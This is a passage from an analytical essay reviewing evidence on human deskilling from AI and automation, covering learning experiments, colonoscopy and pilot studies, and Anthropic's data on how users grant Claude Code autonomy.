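The second experiment gave nearly that result. Liu and colleagues first gave 667 new people three easy problems to do without help, and kept only those who solved at least one. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, which they removed at the same time as the AI. This time they excluded about the same share of each group, 12 and 13 percent. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71 percent of the last three problems and the control group 77 percent. The gap was 0.20 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.36), or one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The AI group skipped slightly more, 10 percent against 7, but that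 could be chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, about 140 in each group, the AI group still did worse, solving 78 percent against 85.

The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions. Of the 168 people left after exclusions, half had the AI assistant for five questions about short texts, and everyone then answered three questions alone. The AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent, a gap of 0.42 SD (0.11 to 0.73). The AI group skipped 8 percent of the questions and the control group skipped 1 percent.

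Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the last problems, and those who wanted hints solved 76 percent. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. These differences may not be the effect of delegating more or less, because people weren't randomly assigned to use the assistant in these ways. The 37 worked alone, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. The more able or determined people probably ignored the assistant, which would leave weaker ones among those who asked for answers. The three easy problems showed no clear difference between these groups, but a test that short could easily miss one.

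The gap could come from a difference in practice or from people becoming less willing to try, but not from forgetting, since people don't forget school fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just practised eleven problems, while many in the AI group had practised hardly any. As for willingness, Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. Each use of the AI then makes the next more attractive. The owner of the delivery firm may react the same way when she goes back to pricing by hand, but she could lose customers if she skips a quote.

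### Tutors that hold back the answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied high-school students in Turkey who were still learning the mathematics they practised. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had textbooks and notes.

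*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better in practice than the control group, but 17 percent worse in an exam they sat without it. Students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch".

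GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it showed no measurable gain on the exam. How well a person does with help is therefore a poor guide to what she can do alone. An owner whose system has set good prices all year can't infer that she could still set them herself.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested a milder restriction in *Designing Against Deskilling*. 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance and gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant ever asked for one. On a test without AI, people who had used the assistant got 62 percent right, and a control group got 65 percent. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 0.80 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51. The experiment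 therefore found no clear harm, but it cannot rule out a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found.

Some of them also saw a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers, and their odds of a correct answer on the test were 1.51 times as high (0.98 to 2.33), though the interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues offered others more points for working alone, which made no clear difference to their test scores.

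### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for over a year but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

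The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that they averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for those without AI. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is about 0.74 SD. With 26 people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. In an experiment of this size, only an observed gap of about 0.56 SD or more is statistically significant, so small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it.

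The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them. If this also holds for an owner, the first ability she fails to develop may be the one she needs to check the system's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use. Four people delegated everything and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65 percent. Another four began with one or two questions, ended by letting the assistant write all the code, and averaged 35 percent. Their half-hour of work is the closest these experiments come to step-by-step delegation. But four people are too few to show much, and they chose this pattern themselves.

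### A day, a week and forty-five days later

All these tests took place soon after the help ended. A loss of effort might be gone by the next day, while a failure to learn might show only later, when people who learned properly still remember the material.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. On a second test a week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group still led by 5.1 points (interval about 1 to 10). Each lead amounts to 0.27 SD. Students with AI were more likely to break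 the rules on the first test, which may explain up to a third of their early lead.

How students used the AI again seems to matter. About half of those who used it worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and their higher test scores largely lasted. Another third had it do the work for them. Their essays scored 0.54 SD higher than the control group's while they had the AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's.

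Two older experiments with delayed tests found no loss of skill either. Lira and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing with or without an AI tool. A day later, the AI group had improved more, though they had put in less effort. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned to program with a code generator did slightly better after a week than those who had learned without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

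The study with the longest delay found the opposite. Fan describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored eleven percentage points lower. These studies used different tasks, people and tools, and none tested the same people at both times, so we can't conclude from them that gains last a week and losses appear after a month.

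Long exposure to AI help doesn't always do harm. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, of an AI tutor set to coach pupils without giving them answers. The estimated gain in mathematics was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The trial is hard to compare with the delivery firm because the firm's system is meant to make decisions, and a system that only coached the owner would leave her as busy as before.

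### Whether people notice

The self-torturer can feel a difference of a few hundred notches, though not of one. People who lose a skill, or fail to gain one, may not notice even a large difference. According to Maier and colleagues, the Turkish students with GPT Base did not recognise that they had done worse.

The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment failed to notice a gain of similar size. After the learning session, they rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10. The two groups' ratings rose by almost the same amount (a difference of 0.02), although the students with AI had learned more. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their learning somewhat better. Those who had worked alone correctly reported that they had learned more. But this comparison between groups doesn't show that any individual programmer with AI knew how much learning they had missed.

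People also predict the effects badly before they try AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25 points, when the real effect was 5.1. Those who had used it guessed 3.8. Outsiders who forecast the result of Lira and colleagues' writing experiment were too pessimistic, expecting practice with AI to help less than practice without it. Some experience may correct such errors, but the students who guessed accurately had just taken a test without AI, which the owner never does unless she arranges it.

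rojasc, in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, describes a semester with 57 students in which those with AI felt more confident and more efficient but did no better in supervised exams. That is a small trial in one teacher's classes. A related mistake appears when people still have the help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people gained about 3 points with AI but overestimated their own score by about 4.

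Quinn's self-torturer can count his $10,000, but the owner may misjudge even her gain, and could make a handover that gains her nothing. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed they had been 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. The tools have improved since then, but the programmers misjudged their own speed, and better tools won't necessarily correct that.

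Maier and colleagues' experiment suggests a partial remedy. People who saw notes on how much they had asked of the assistant delegated less, though they didn't become noticeably better at predicting their own test scores. An owner can likewise keep a record of how many prices she set, even though she can't feel how good she still is at pricing.

### Skills lost and skills never learned

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, distinguishes "deskilling", the loss of an ability someone already had, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it. The owner faces deskilling if she hands over pricing after setting prices for fifteen years, and never-skilling if she hands over borrowing before she has ever negotiated a loan.

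| Experiment | Skill | Time with AI | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions, learned at school | About 15 minutes in all | 0.20 SD worse |
| Maier and colleagues | Fractions, learned at school | Ten practice problems | No clear difference |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics, still being taught | Four 90-minute sessions | 0.19 SD worse |
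| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming library | Up to 35 minutes | 0.74 SD worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | A new topic | Up to 35 minutes | 0.27 SD better, also after a week |

Only the two experiments with fractions tested an ability people already had, and neither lasted long enough for disuse to damage it. The others measured differences in how much people learned. They are good evidence that someone who delegates the hard part of a new task may not learn it, but weak evidence about an experienced person who stops practicing, which is the case Huang and Vishnoi's forgetting term describes. The doctors and pilots who worked with automation for months or years are closer to that case.

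In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to, so the help may not have caused the difference.

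If the owner's handovers follow the same pattern, their order matters. She loses little at first by delegating work she has already mastered. If she delegates work she has yet to learn, she gives up an ability she could have had. A test might show a decline in a skill she once had, but it would not reveal never-skilling, because she would have no earlier performance to compare with.

### How fast a lost skill comes back

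None of these experiments measured recovery. Liu and colleagues gave people three problems after removing the AI, which is too few to show whether the gap was closing. They say they don't know whether the gap would last for hours or days. A simple extension could give both groups thirty problems. If the AI group had only lost the habit of trying, or missed some practice, it should catch up after a handful. If catching up took most of the thirty, the harm would be more serious.

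Older research on memory gives some reason to hope that people can relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. Although he had forgotten most of the lists, relearning them took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. He tested only himself, and memorizing nonsense syllables is very different from pricing a delivery, so the figures don't transfer directly.

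The general finding does expose a gap in the models. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, only a person's present skill affects how fast she learns. Beth, who fell from 0.50 to 0.17, therefore needs as long to get back to 0.50 as a beginner at 0.17 needs to reach it. If she relearned in a fifth less time, she would need about 1.9 units instead of 2.4, and her total extra loss would fall from 0.48 to about 0.38. That is still far more than the 0.1 her firm could afford in the earlier example, so the firm would still run out of money before she recovered.

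An owner may also overestimate how hard it would be to go back to setting prices herself. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much effort simple tasks would take without AI, which may make them use it more. If she makes the same mistake about pricing, she could leave it to the system because she dreads a few bad weeks that would be easier than she expects.

Some evidence suggests that people who stop using AI for a while don't go straight back to their old habits. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared a group that gave up AI for a period with a control group. Two weeks after the ban ended, the first group still reported using AI less. Usage records from 172 people pointed the same way, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment measured reliance, not skill, but it suggests that Beth might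 keep doing some of her own pricing after a period without the system, even though the model predicts that she will return to whichever method gives better results.

### Exercises and decisions

These experiments tested one level of AI use. Researchers gave people the full assistant and then removed it, so nobody had to decide after each step whether to delegate another. To find out whether the harm from small handovers accumulates, they could let some people use AI on three of twelve problems, others on six and others on nine. If the loss of skill grew steadily, each step would do about the same harm. If, after a longer trial, people just above some level of use ended up far behind people just below it, that would support the dividing line in the models.

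No one in these experiments owned the task as a principal owns a decision. The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments earned the same whether or not they solved a problem, and so did the programmers. Contractor and Reyes told students that their payment depended on their performance, and those students gained from AI. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the payment caused this, but people with a stake in the result may ask the AI for explanations more often and for answers less. But a principal also has a stronger reason than a volunteer to let the AI do the work, because she needs the time for other things.

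The experiments are also short compared with the owner's case, in which the first two handovers alone take half a year. *When AI performs, what remains?* finds that most research covers minutes to weeks and that claims about organisations rest largely on inference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes tests 7 to 14 days after people last used the AI, and later tests for professional use, because a one-week test can't show what happens over months.

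Many of the studies are also too small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of reliability. Liu and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 SD in their second experiment. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Theirs had about 290 in each, more than most earlier studies, which left about a one in three chance of missing it.

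## Observational studies: endoscopists and pilots who worked with automation

The endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube) and airline pilots in these studies had mastered their work by hand before they used automation, as the owner had mastered pricing. But the researchers had less control than in an experiment, so a heavier workload, different patients or the passage of time could explain some of the results.

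### Four centres in Poland

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, and so delegates much less than the whole procedure.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. In a trial there, the AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies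 and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in seventeen. It remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The rate fell at every centre, as the published counts show:

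| Centre | Before AI | After, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

Rates fell most at centres 1 and 3, which had the highest rates to begin with. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good quarter to be followed by an ordinary one. That may explain why rates fell more at these two centres than at the others, but not why they fell at all four, unless all four had a lucky quarter at the same time.

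### Busier doctors and different patients

The increase in workload is a more serious problem. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, or from about 42 to 73 per endoscopist. Doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

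The patients changed too. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised the detection rate. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex accounts for both changes, but patients from a waiting list may differ in other ways. The records lacked the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients.

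The examinations with AI don't settle whether hurry or deskilling explains the decline. In the same busy months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. Hurry would lower the rates both with and without AI, and deskilling could do the same if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

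Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for other reasons, since experienced people don't change much in three months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment where endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another where doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer help. If this is right, the endoscopists lost some vigilance but kept their knowledge, as Liu and colleagues suspected of people who gave up on fractions.

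Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but object to the word "deskilling". They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish data show little sign of a compensating gain, but also no drop in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. Doctors found an average of 0.062 per examination before exposure to AI and 0.063 after.

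In their reply in the same issue, Budzyń and two of his colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must establish whether the effect is real. That seems the right level of confidence. The fall is too large and consistent to ignore, but the workload doubled at a time that makes the effect of AI hard to isolate.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

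| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The adjusted results after AI did not differ clearly from those before it in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end of that interval would mean their rate fell to about 23 percent, so a real loss is possible. The Polish estimate, 0.69, is below that interval. But the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, a similar loss could have gone undetected in the Norwegian study.

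The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of these endoscopists may have been reluctant to use it effectively. People who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

Pedersen and colleagues think their results differ from those of Budzyń and colleagues in Poland because the two studies tested doctors at different times. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it on other days. Deskilling might therefore be temporary.

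A study from Japan counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they too were regular AI users when they worked without it. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

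The Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, so nobody can tell whether these doctors would have improved more without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the study, notes that it took place at one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly reports that the fall in Poland occurred especially among less experienced doctors; every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

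### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation much longer than endoscopists have. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a NASA flight simulator. Cockpit automation is older than the owner's system, and it is narrower because it follows a route the crew enters instead of choosing one.

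The pilots flew with three levels of help. At the highest level, an autopilot controlled the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilots moved the controls themselves, while a display called the flight director showed them which movements to make and another system set the engine power. At the lowest level, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. Casner and colleagues recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the instruments showed the aircraft fully off course.

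| Errors during arrival, out of 48 assignments each | Autopilot | Flight director | Basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The differences in this table could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact but somewhat rusty, even though only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practised without the flight director.

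On one measure, pilots did worst at the middle level of automation. After abandoning a landing, a busy phase of flight, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and 2 of 32 without it. The owner who keeps half of a task may likewise find that her half and the AI's work poorly together, so taking back part of a decision won't necessarily restore half of her old performance.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. Casner and colleagues made them navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which none of them ever practised. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large probably came from overlooking an instruction or losing track of the next step, rather than from poor handling of the aircraft. Casner and colleagues also silenced the cockpit's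 automatic warnings and introduced three instrument failures, including false airspeeds on every display. The pilots had more frequent and serious problems with tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map and recognising failures.

To find out why, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when flying on the basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered when automation was on. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep these skills if they follow closely what the automation does. But less able pilots may also be more likely to drift off, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from this study of 16 people.

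Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they did not observe skills fading. They inferred it from the pilots' earlier training and from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

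*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a 2024 US government report, compares eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to suffer more than planning, predicting and communicating. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work was especially vulnerable. An owner could therefore lose her understanding of the system as well as her skill at pricing. But the groups are very small, and the pilots in two of them had stopped flying altogether, so the comparison is evidence about time away from flying rather than about working with automation.

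### Practice by rule

Aviation authorities, rather than pilots themselves, decide when a pilot is out of practice. In the United States, an airline may use a pilot on a type of aircraft only if the pilot has made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous ninety days. Casner and colleagues note that general rules allow six months of inactivity for flying by instruments, but almost two years for flying by sight without passengers.

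In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and the European regulator gave similar advice. Since 2019, US airline pilots have also had to practise flying by hand in simulators, including with unreliable airspeed readings. Standard procedures require crews to check the automation, for example by estimating for themselves where to begin a descent.

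There is little evidence that such practice works. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, and found that these significantly affected how well they flew on basic instruments. But the pilots were not assigned to practise more or less, so those with more practice may have differed in other ways. Among Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots, recent practice made no clear difference to hand-flying. Neither study compared airlines before and after they adopted a rule.

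The rules may also protect the wrong skills. Three take-offs and landings exercise manual flying skills, which seem to last fairly well without much practice. Pilots' own habits also favour these skills. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator, 11 sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but none practised navigating without the flight computer. An owner who set a few routine prices every month might likewise be practising the wrong skill if her harder task is noticing when the market has changed.

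Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for doctors, that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. Yet in the months after AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more practice than most hospitals could schedule. If the fall in detection was real, that practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback, such as a second doctor checking for what the first one missed, because inspecting carelessly without AI only reinforces the habit.

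### Whether they could notice

The Polish endoscopists knew which days the AI was on, but each had little chance of noticing a decline in their unaided work. In the three months after the AI was introduced, each did about 34 examinations without it on average. They would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one, and chance alone often moves the count by two or three. A doctor would need about 820 examinations at each rate to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall in their own results. At the busier pace, each set of 820 would take nearly three years.

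Missed adenomas also leave no sign at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who conducted the study. Budzyń and colleagues worked from medical records and did not report asking the doctors what they had noticed, so there is no direct evidence of whether the doctors sensed a decline. But the arithmetic suggests that they could have lost a fifth of their detection rate without any of them being able to tell from experience.

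Pilots get quicker feedback on some skills than on others. When they drifted off the landing path in the simulator, they quickly noticed and broke off the approach. But a pilot who is getting worse at keeping track of position sees nothing wrong on an ordinary flight, because the map display shows where the aircraft is. The 2024 US report recommends training pilots to assess themselves, which would help only if the training included tasks that the automation normally does for them.

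### Counting the benefit

Taken at face value, the overall result in Poland was worse after the AI arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 24.0 percent of patients across all examinations, with and without the AI, compared with 28.4 percent before. In Norway, the AI made no clear difference for experienced doctors but helped inexperienced ones while they used it. In Japan, doctors had higher detection rates with the AI.

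These rates are only a proxy for what matters to patients, which is avoiding cancer. In a randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI increased the number of adenomas found, mainly very small ones, but made no difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors using AI also remove 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures that prevent no cancers. Another 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, says that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths.

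The Japanese data even raise the possibility that AI distracts doctors from serious growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found invasive cancers more often in the group without AI. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres. Growths of that size are hard to overlook, so the team thinks the two patient groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That seems plausible, but such a difference would also cast doubt on the study's more favourable findings.

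The benefit is easier to see for pilots, who made 5 errors in 144 assignments with the autopilot and 13 in 144 on basic instruments during arrival in the simulator. Delegation seems to leave them better off in ordinary flying, but their loss of skill matters when the automation fails. Their position is similar to that of the owner whose system saves her money every year until it changes and she can't correct it, except that pilots train for the failure and she may not.

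### Nobody has watched the skill return

None of these studies recorded both a loss of skill and a recovery in the same people. Budzyń and colleagues measured an apparent loss but did not follow the doctors after taking the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away and found that performance was about the same as before its introduction, but they had not tested the doctors without AI during the period of use. Their suggestion that deskilling wears off therefore combines a fall in Poland with a normal result in Norway, from studies with different doctors, software and measures. Casner and colleagues did not retest their pilots after practice.

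Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under different conditions in a random order. To measure recovery, such a trial would have to include some unaided examinations while the doctors were using AI and many more in the months after they stopped. If the decline in detection came from lapsed vigilance, detection might recover within weeks. If recovery took at least as long as the decline, an owner would have reason to fear that reversal costs grow as they do in the models. A doctor who has worked with AI for ten years may recover differently from one who has used it for a single winter.

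## Usage records and surveys: how people extend delegation to AI

Hospitals and airlines introduced automation all at once, so the studies of endoscopists and pilots reveal little about how people extend delegation step by step. Companies that sell AI systems can see more of this because they record what users let the systems do. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has published several analyses of such records that show roughly how large the steps are. But Anthropic profits when people delegate to Claude, and its own models did most of the classifying.

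### Letting the system act without asking

Claude Code is a tool that writes and runs computer code. In early 2026, its default setting required users to approve each action, but they could switch to full auto-approve, which lets Claude act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

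Spread evenly, that is a rise of about 0.03 percentage points per session, which is even smaller than a notch, but it is an average over many people. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 auto-approve everything from the first day, 60 never do, and the other 20 switch to it permanently at different times. The average rises gradually from 20 to 40 percent, although each of those last 20 users went from approving every action by hand to auto-approving everything in a single session. Anthropic describes the rise as a steady accumulation of trust, but sudden switches at different times would produce the same curve.

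Some of the rise may also come from differences between users who reach 750 sessions and those who don't. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced one kind of checking with another, unlike the owner of the delivery firm, who simply reads one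 fewer reply each week. The counts don't show whether they step in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Most people's delegation hardly grew, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds throughout. Only the longest turns, one in a thousand, grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and they have since become somewhat shorter. Their length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks trust and ambition among its keenest users were partly responsible.

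### Clicks, rules and defaults

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, users approve 97 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A busy programmer may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Most commands are harmless, so we would expect even careful users to have a high approval rate. Anthropic thinks many users approve without reading, but it made this argument while promoting a feature that replaces the requests.

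Users can also choose "don't ask again" or write a rule that lets a whole class of commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules permit almost anything. Writing a rule takes little more effort than a few approvals, but it covers every later command of its type, whereas each turn of the dial in Quinn's puzzle adds only one notch.

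Then, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen a setting. In this mode, an automated checker reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Unlike the self-torturer, who alone controls the dial, a user who had approved every command on 13 August might approve hardly any the next day without having decided anything.

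| Step | Who takes it | What it hands over | How to take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one command | The user | One action | Refuse the next one |
| "Don't ask again" | The user | Every later command of that type | Remove the rule |
| Full auto-approve | The user | Every action in the session | Change the setting |
| A new default | Anthropic | Most actions in new sessions | Press two keys |

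Of these steps, only a single approval is close to the size of a notch in the self-torturer puzzle, and it doesn't affect the next request. The steps with lasting effects are larger.

### What people keep for themselves

The same users who approve 97 percent of commands reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They seem to care much more about what Claude sets out to do than how it does it.

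Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides similar evidence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified them as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and credited each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions, a division similar to that of the owner who delegates routes but still chooses her customers. This is consistent with *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, since people delegated most lower-level decisions while keeping most higher-level ones.

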